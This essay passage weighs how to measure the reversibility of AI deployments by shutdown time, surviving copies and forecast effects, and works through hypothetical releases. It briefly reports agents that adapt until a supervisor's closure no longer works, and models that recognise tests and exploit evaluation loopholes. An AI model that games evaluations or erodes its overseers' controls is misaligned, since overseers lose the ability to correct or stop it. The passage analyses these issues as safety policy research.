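| Hosted tutor, 20 million users | Yes | Many |
| Open-weight moss model, 40 downloads | No | Few |
| Open-weight tutor, 20 million downloads | No | Many |

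The hosted moss model is the best of the four and the open-weight tutor is the worst, whatever anyone cares about most. The other two have no agreed order. Mathematicians call this a partial order. One item ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so some pairs are unranked. For example, a flat that is larger and cheaper than another is better, but if it is larger and more expensive, the choice depends on how much an extra room is worth to the person choosing.

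Two deployments can be unranked without being equal. If the hosted tutor and the open-weight moss model were equal, any small improvement to one would put it ahead. Suppose five of the forty strangers delete their copies of the moss model. That improves its position slightly, but it still isn't clearly better than the tutor, so the two can't have been equal.

One could fairly object that the table mixes up reversibility with harm. A few mislabelled mosses are a smaller problem than millions of confused pupils, but they aren't a more reversible one. If we compared only the share of effects that someone could undo, the two cases might not differ. But anyone deciding about a release needs to know both that share and how much harm would be left.

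Bergen met the same difficulty with his two conditions, the ability to stop and the ability to undo. He sees no common scale for them and expects that balancing them will take practical or political judgement. The reversibility paradox makes such trade-offs more common. When a company improves one ability at the expense of the other, its new deployment is neither better nor worse than the old one until somebody decides which ability matters more.

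### Weights and thresholds

One way to settle such cases is to weight each count and add the results. The two-period formula already does this, because r and u each have a weight of 6. A release that the company can stop perfectly but not repair is therefore worth 10, the same as one it can repair perfectly but not stop.

That tie comes from assuming that only one period follows the discovery. With ten periods, the release would be worth 22 + 60r + 6u, because an unstoppable model would keep doing harm in each one. Stopping the model would then matter ten times as much as repairing the first period's damage. The weights therefore depend on how long the harm would last, and people who disagree about that will rank the same two releases differently.

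Weights are also uncertain when the harms are of different kinds. Suppose we score the hosted tutor 1 for stopping and 0.2 for how few effects it leaves, and the open-weight moss model 0 and 0.9. The tutor comes out ahead if stopping gets more than about 41% of the weight, but we can't determine from the facts whether it should. People trade off goods they don't regard as interchangeable, as Sunstein observed, but they needn't agree on the rate. A sensible compromise is to publish the scoring weights and say how far they could change before the order changed. If one deployment comes out ahead under any weights a reasonable person might choose, the dispute about weights doesn't affect the ranking.

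Setting a separate threshold for each measure avoids having to weigh one against another. A regulator could require that a developer be able to end all use within a day and correct 90% of the harmful effects within a year. The hosted tutor would pass the first test and probably fail the second. The open-weight moss model would fail the first, and would pass the second if its users corrected their labels. The regulator still wouldn't know which model was more reversible overall, but it often doesn't need to know that to decide which releases to allow.

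Applied strictly, though, this rule would ban a harmless program for identifying moss because forty people have copies of it. The requirement to end all use makes sense only for models that could do serious harm, so the threshold should rise with the potential harm. The developer of the moss model could then publish it freely, while the tutor's provider would have to show how it would reach 20 million pupils who had learned percentages the wrong way. Somebody would have to estimate the potential harm before release, with the same uncertainty that made the two-thirds line so unstable.

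## What a reversibility metric should track

A reversibility metric estimates, before release, how far, how fast or at what cost somebody could reverse a deployment. It might be the hours a provider needs to end access, the number of copies of the model likely to survive, or the share of the effects that would remain at a later date. A regulator who wants to set thresholds has to choose what to measure, and the choice matters because a company will work hardest on whichever number its regulator checks.

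### The argument from second chances

One argument for tracking effects goes like this:

1. People value reversibility because it gives them a second chance.
2. They have a second chance only if the first mistake has not destroyed the means of correcting it.
3. Withdrawing a model does not ensure that those means survive.

If this is true, a company could score perfectly on withdrawing a model without undoing the effects that made people want reversibility. A metric should therefore track a deployment's effects on the world as well as how quickly someone can stop it.

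Suppose two countries each use a hosted agent to tidy their land registry, the official record of who owns which property. Both agents have the same fault, and over a fortnight each wrongly merges thousands of different people's entries. Both providers switch their agent off within a minute of hearing about it. The first country's registry kept every earlier version of its records, so clerks can separate the entries again. In the second country, the agent had also deleted the old versions to save space. Officials there want to fix the registry and have the authority to do it, but they no longer know who owned which property.

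The two releases get the same score on any measure of withdrawal, but only the first country has a second chance.

### Is a second chance what people want?

Reversibility lets a company learn something and then choose again, a benefit economists call option value. It also lets people correct errors, which is valuable even if nobody chooses again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how much software work to automate, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, a patient on the wrong dose would have just as good a reason to want the right one if the company had gone bankrupt the day after it switched the assistant off and could not deploy another.

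The argument starts from an incomplete account of why reversibility matters. But that is not a reason to measure withdrawal instead of effects, because the patient's reason is also about effects.

A better objection is that a second chance may only mean the chance to make the same decision again. Withdrawal always provides that, because a company that withdraws a model can decide again whether to release it. This kind of second chance is much more useful to the company than to the people its product affects. Officials in the second country can also decide again whether to let an agent edit their registry, but that does little to help them because the registry is already ruined.

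### What a mistake can destroy

To correct a mistake, people need somebody who notices it, records of what changed, the authority and ability to act, and often something to use instead. A deployment can damage any of these. Even then, the mistake is reversible as long as people can still correct it in time. For example, a hospital that has let its pharmacists go may be able to borrow some from a neighbouring hospital.

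More seriously, the appeal to second chances supports a narrower conclusion than intended. A patient's death doesn't stop the hospital from correcting its other patients' doses. If second chances were all that mattered, the metric would count a deleted log, which could prevent those corrections, and ignore the death.

A defender could reply that the death counts because the patient has no second chance, but this would make the argument circular. Every permanent loss would then take away somebody's second chance, so "giving people a second chance" would mean the same as undoing effects.

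It seems better to track both the effects that harm people and those that make later mistakes harder to correct. A regulator can check much of the second group before release, without forecasting anything, by finding out whether the registry keeps old versions, how long the provider keeps its logs, and whether the clerks can still do the work by hand.

*Can You Undo It?* includes a rule of this kind for single actions. An agent may treat an edit as restorable because the system saves the earlier state, but only if the system confirms the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the action goes back to its riskier class. A similar rule for the land registry would have stopped the agent from merging anything until somebody confirmed that the old versions were safe.

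### When stopping is enough

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) provides some evidence that withdrawing a change leaves its effects in place. Wang and Qi studied agents that an automated system improves without a human author. The system rewrote the instructions of an agent that deals with simulated airline customers, and they ran three of the rewritten versions on 50 tasks. Each version changed the outcome of about a quarter of the tasks. Two runs of the unchanged agent differed on 8% of the tasks, so the rewrites changed about 17% beyond ordinary variation.

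When Wang and Qi restored the saved instructions, the agent behaved as it had before. In a real deployment, though, the altered outcomes would already have affected customers. Across the three versions, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so anyone looking only at the average success rate would have seen almost no change. The experiment was small and changed only instructions, but it is hard to see why outcomes would be easier to undo after a larger change.

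The strongest reply is that stopping further harm is often enough of a second chance. Most faults do their damage gradually. If a fault would do the same harm every day for 1,000 days, stopping it after 30 days prevents 97% of the total. Much of the remaining 3% may not need repair. If a museum's assistant gives the wrong opening hours, some visitors lose an afternoon and come back the next day, and nobody expects the museum to make up for the lost time.

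The claim that withdrawal does not *ensure* a second chance is weak, because nothing does, including repair. The choice of metric should depend mainly on how often withdrawal is enough, and for ordinary chatbots it may well be enough in most cases.

But withdrawal is not enough if most of the harm happens before anyone notices, as when an agent empties an account in a minute. It also falls short if the effects keep growing on their own, or if the mistake destroys the means of correcting it. People can often tell before release whether one of these conditions applies. Withdrawal is often enough, but a metric that records only withdrawal can't distinguish the museum from the second land registry.

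### The case for timing a shutdown

Time to withdraw has a great advantage over the alternatives because a provider can rehearse it. The company can run ten drills before launch, have an outside observer time them, and publish the slowest and typical results, all without predicting anything about users or society. A company that tries to improve its score will also end up with a list of its channels and a tested way to close each one, which it will need in a real emergency. Anthropic's ability to act within hours mattered a good deal when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5.

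A drill shows that the provider can stop, but not that it would be willing to. The drill can also be a bad test without anyone realising. Wang and Qi found a failure like this in their own company's software, where an AI judge was supposed to give training data a lower score if too many examples came from one source. In the setting the company used, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and reported no error. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property that a check is meant to measure and seeing whether the score changes.

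The same test would work for a shutdown drill. An inspector could secretly leave one channel open, such as a cloud partner's copy of the service, and see whether the provider still reports a complete withdrawal. If it does, the withdrawal times it reported earlier are unreliable.

A company with a good reversibility score, such as one that can switch its model off in ten minutes, may also feel free to release a riskier model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns of a similar problem with reliability evaluations, which people could use to justify deploying an agent too early if they treat a good result as sufficient.

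### The case for counting copies

Surviving copies of a model limit what anyone can control later. A provider can speed up its shutdown process after release, and a hospital can get better at correcting charts, but once a stranger has the weights, the developer cannot reliably get them back. If a regulator can measure only one thing before release, there is a good case for choosing surviving copies.

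Counting copies also covers harms that no one has thought of yet, which a forecast of effects can't include. If a model turns out in three years to be useful for some new kind of fraud, a developer that kept the only copy can still respond.

The number of stray copies means little by itself, because one copy may be enough for a catastrophe while thousands of copies of a harmless model hardly matter. It also doesn't measure the damage to the land registries, which was in the records and involved no stray copies.

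### The case for forecasting effects

People care about a deployment's effects. They want a fast shutdown because it limits harm, and a stray copy of the model does no harm if no one runs it.

Somebody has to forecast a deployment's effects. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Forecasting what a model will have done in ten years is an extreme case of this dilemma, and the company making the forecast usually wants to release the model.

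One reply is that people can score forecasts. If a company publishes a range for the share of an effect that will remain after 90 days, and someone independent checks it, then after several releases people will know how accurate the company's forecasts are. This works much less well for a ten-year forecast, because the managers who made it will probably have left by then.

Some effects can also be measured before release. Wang and Qi define a change's "blast radius" as the share of tasks whose outcome it alters, and they measured it on a fixed set of test tasks. They say this gives only a lower limit, and that a real side effect such as a refund has to be tracked at the point where the agent uses its tools. But a lower limit of 17% is more useful to a customer than an assurance that the change is "fully reversible".

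### Rollback tools and kill switches

Some researchers have already proposed ways of measuring reversibility. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents an economic model of why AI companies go quiet, release a burst of small patches, and occasionally make a large change, called a pivot. Unlike patches, pivots are expensive and hard to reverse. Reversibility matters in the model because of debt. If a firm defaults, whoever takes it over may have to pay for the change the firm had put off, and that cost limits how far debt can distort the firm's decisions.

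To test this, Buhai suggests estimating a company's reversibility from public documents. The signs he would look for include:

- documented rollback tools, kill switches and feature flags (settings that turn one feature on or off without replacing the whole product);
- the share of changelog entries that concern separate parts, such as filters;
- words like "reverted" and "rolled back" in the changelog;
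- whether the system that runs the model seems to be one block or several components.

An outsider can easily collect these proxies for many companies at once. But Buhai leaves the data collection to later work, so they are still untested. The wording of changelogs seems especially unreliable, because a company that makes frequent mistakes and describes them frankly would look very reversible, while one that has never needed a rollback would have nothing to report.

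Buhai also proposes certifying companies' reversibility. Buhai says a certificate is useful only if it depends on practical tests, such as how long a rollback takes, whether a fault in one part spreads to others, and whether an auditor can check what happened.

These proxies measure a company's ability to change its own product. A developer with excellent rollback tools could score well even if 50,000 strangers had downloaded the model's weights. The proxies would also give the two land registries' agents the same score if their providers had the same tools, because they don't measure what happened to the records. The economic model's welfare measure counts only the firm's value and the benefit to its buyers, so it leaves out harm to bystanders. That is reasonable for a theory of release dates and debt, but a regulator would be using the proxies for a different purpose.

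### Closing a region

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) considers groups of agents that keep learning after release. Its example is a delivery company in which different agents plan routes, check them, send out vehicles, and repair broken communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Later, the checking agents start saving old routes for reuse and the repair agents learn to restore failed links, so vehicles still enter the region the next time the supervisor tries to close it.

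The supervisor can still withhold routes, but this no longer has any effect. Deliveries had been getting faster and no agent had broken a rule, so no one would have noticed the problem from the company's ordinary figures.

Han and Boyle call such a group reversible as long as the supervisor has at least one authorised intervention, J, for which

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that a specified harm still happens over a fixed period, allowing for the ways in which agents might adapt. Service(J) is the useful work that continues. The ceiling ε and the floor u are limits that somebody has to choose. With a ceiling of 1% and a floor of 80%, the delivery company might look like this (the figures are invented):

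| Intervention | Risk of a delivery into the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere that continue | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 60% | 95% | No |
| Require a current permit for each dispatch | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

If the company adds the permit check before the agents learn to do without fresh routes, the group stays reversible. Otherwise, the supervisor eventually has no action that meets both limits. Han and Boyle call the lowest risk achievable at each level of service the "revocability frontier", and they want developers to recheck it before each update.

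The service floor makes this a more demanding test than withdrawal, since a total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any floor above zero. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 would fail a floor that counted the model's American users, because the company couldn't reliably identify foreigners and so cut off everyone. The definition also covers control that gradually stops working, which a drill on launch day would miss. In effect, it makes part of the second-chance argument measurable by checking whether the system's growth has destroyed the means of stopping it.

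Han and Boyle also distinguish an intervention that works from one that the records can show to work. If one agent has passed on its authority to dispatch vehicles and nobody logged the change, the permit check may still be effective, but the supervisor has no grounds for relying on it. They suggest keeping a list of what each control blocks, what it assumes, and which events should prompt a new test. They also think stopping should require less evidence than restarting, so different people might hold the right to restrict and the right to restore.

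The main thing Han and Boyle's definition leaves out is what has already happened. They acknowledge that physical consequences may persist, because they want to reverse the group's ability to cause a particular harm. Suppose the region was closed because of a flood, and a driver drowned before the supervisor got the permit check working. Under their definition, the group would be reversible once the check worked, even though the driver had died.

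The definition also requires someone to name the harm in advance and estimate a worst case, which will be hard for a new system. It applies within a "declared deployment boundary", which a developer could draw around its own servers, leaving out every downloaded copy. Han and Boyle want researchers to fix the prohibited harm before testing, so that no design can look safe because the harm was defined more narrowly. The boundary needs to be fixed before testing for the same reason.

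### Measures for single agents

Proposals for individual agents tend to measure whichever part is easiest to restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state (its context and beliefs) from the state of the world. The agent's state can always be restored because it is only data, but the world's state can be restored only in part. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee the reversal of effects outside the system. An agent could therefore score 100% on restoring its own state even though the emails it sent are still in other people's inboxes.

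Besides the blast radius, Wang and Qi record whether undoing a change needs fresh approval and how much of the old behaviour returns. When they hid the original instructions and had the system write its own undo, the share of tasks on which the agent matched its old behaviour was about 16 percentage points lower than it should have been. A developer that says it could "train the model back" is therefore making a weaker claim than one that kept the old version.

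Their rule is that a change may go live without a human's approval only if the old version exists and somebody has measured how reliable the automatic checker is. Oddly, the rule leaves out the blast radius, the effects that no undo can repair, even though the researchers measured it. Perhaps they left it out because it is difficult to say how large a blast radius is too large.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions, their scope and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine its risk. Shi and DiFranzo would have developers state what can be undone, by whom and within what time, which is close to asking for several numbers instead of one. They also want "undo" to describe consequences instead of commands, because restoring a file on one computer doesn't recall a version already sent to users.

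### A profile of three releases

A profile lists several measures without combining them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends reporting something similar for reliability alongside an agent's accuracy. A profile shows trade-offs that an average can hide, but two sensible regulators could read the same profile and reach opposite decisions.

Suppose three companies each discover a fault in a product after 60 days. All the numbers in the next three paragraphs are assumptions chosen to show how the method works.

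The first product is a hosted assistant that helps people with their tax returns, and it has told some of them to claim a relief that doesn't exist. Drills show that the company can end access in two hours. The company holds the only known copy of the model, but there is a 1% chance that somebody has stolen one. One in ten of the wrong returns will never be corrected, because the taxpayers have died or moved abroad. Taxpayers are correcting the others, and the number of those still wrong halves every 45 days.

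The second is an open-weight coding model that writes login pages with a security flaw. People have downloaded it 50,000 times. The developer takes down the model's download page within an hour and asks everyone to delete the model, and 40% do. The other users keep creating flawed login pages. At first, the number they add each day equals 1% of the flawed pages that existed when the developer acted. That rate halves every six months as they move to newer models. Owners repair or replace flawed pages, both old and new, at a pace that would halve the total every two years if no more were added.

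The third is an agent that pays invoices for small firms and has paid many fake ones. The firms' banks can block its payments in six minutes. One bank also has a copy of the model, and there is a 10% chance that the bank will fail to delete it. The chance of theft is again 1%. The banks recover 20% of the money within 30 days and nothing after that.

| | Hosted tax assistant | Open-weight coding model | Payment agent |
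|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to end access | 2 | Never (1 for the developer's own page) | 0.1 |
| Expected surviving copies outside the company | 0.01 | 30,000 | 0.11 |
| Effects left after 30 days | 67% | 125% | 80% |
| Effects left after ten years | 10% | 14% | 80% |
| Who can reverse them | Taxpayers, if the tax office accepts corrections | The owner of each website | Banks for a month, then anyone willing to refund the money |

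The tax assistant's figure at 30 days is 67% because a tenth never changes and the rest halves every 45 days (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^(30/45) ≈ 0.67). The coding model is above 100% at 30 days because its remaining users add flawed pages faster than owners fix them.

The ranking depends on the notion of reversal:

| Measure | Most reversible | Middle | Least reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to end access | Payment agent | Tax assistant | Coding model |
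| Surviving copies | Tax assistant | Payment agent | Coding model |
| Effects after 30 days | Tax assistant | Payment agent | Coding model |
| Effects after ten years | Tax assistant | Coding model | Payment agent |

The payment agent is the easiest to stop but has the most lasting effects. The coding model can never be fully withdrawn, but software gets replaced over time, so the share of its damage that remains after ten years is smaller than the payment agent's. The tax assistant is more reversible than the coding model on every measure. Ranking the payment agent against either of the others requires deciding which measures matter more.

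### How much to trust the numbers

The figures in the first two rows of the profile would be fairly solid for a real release, because the company can time a shutdown and knows roughly who has the files. The ten-year row is much less certain. If owners replaced their login pages half as fast, so that the total halved every four years instead of two, the coding model's 14% would become 71%. Nobody could be confident before release about which rate was right.

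Measuring at only two dates can also miss what happens between them. On the original assumptions, the number of flawed pages climbs to about 230% of its starting level after about a year, then falls, but the figures for 30 days and ten years don't show this. A company that wanted to make the model look good could leave out the first year without stating anything false.

The payment agent's 80% depends on whether the provider refunds the firms. If the provider had insurance and refunded them within a month, the only harm left would be the 5% that fell on firms that had already closed. The agent would then be the most reversible of the three on everything except copies, even though the model, the fault and the shutdown procedure would be the same.

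The tax assistant's score depends on the tax office accepting late corrections. If the office stopped accepting them after 30 days, about two thirds of the harm would become permanent, and the assistant's provider could do nothing about it. This is a reason to include the row on who can reverse the effects, even though it isn't a number.

### Getting a decision out of a profile

A regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer can set a minimum for each line. Wang and Qi's rule bases the decision on whichever is weaker, the checker or the ability to undo a change, so a strong checker doesn't make up for a change that nobody can undo. As with the moss model, the minimums should be less demanding when a model could do little damage.

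Their treatment of missing measurements is also worth copying. If a company leaves a line blank, the regulator should treat it as a failure, not as a zero. Otherwise a company would do best by measuring its shutdown time carefully and never checking what users had done with the model's answers.

The best argument for a profile may be that each line points to a different fix. The tax assistant gave bad advice for 60 days, so halving its shutdown time would prevent only an hour more of it, while writing to every affected taxpayer in the week of the shutdown might help a great deal. The payment agent's provider should buy insurance, or hold each large payment for a day so that a person can check it. The coding model's developer has to take nearly every useful step before publishing the weights.
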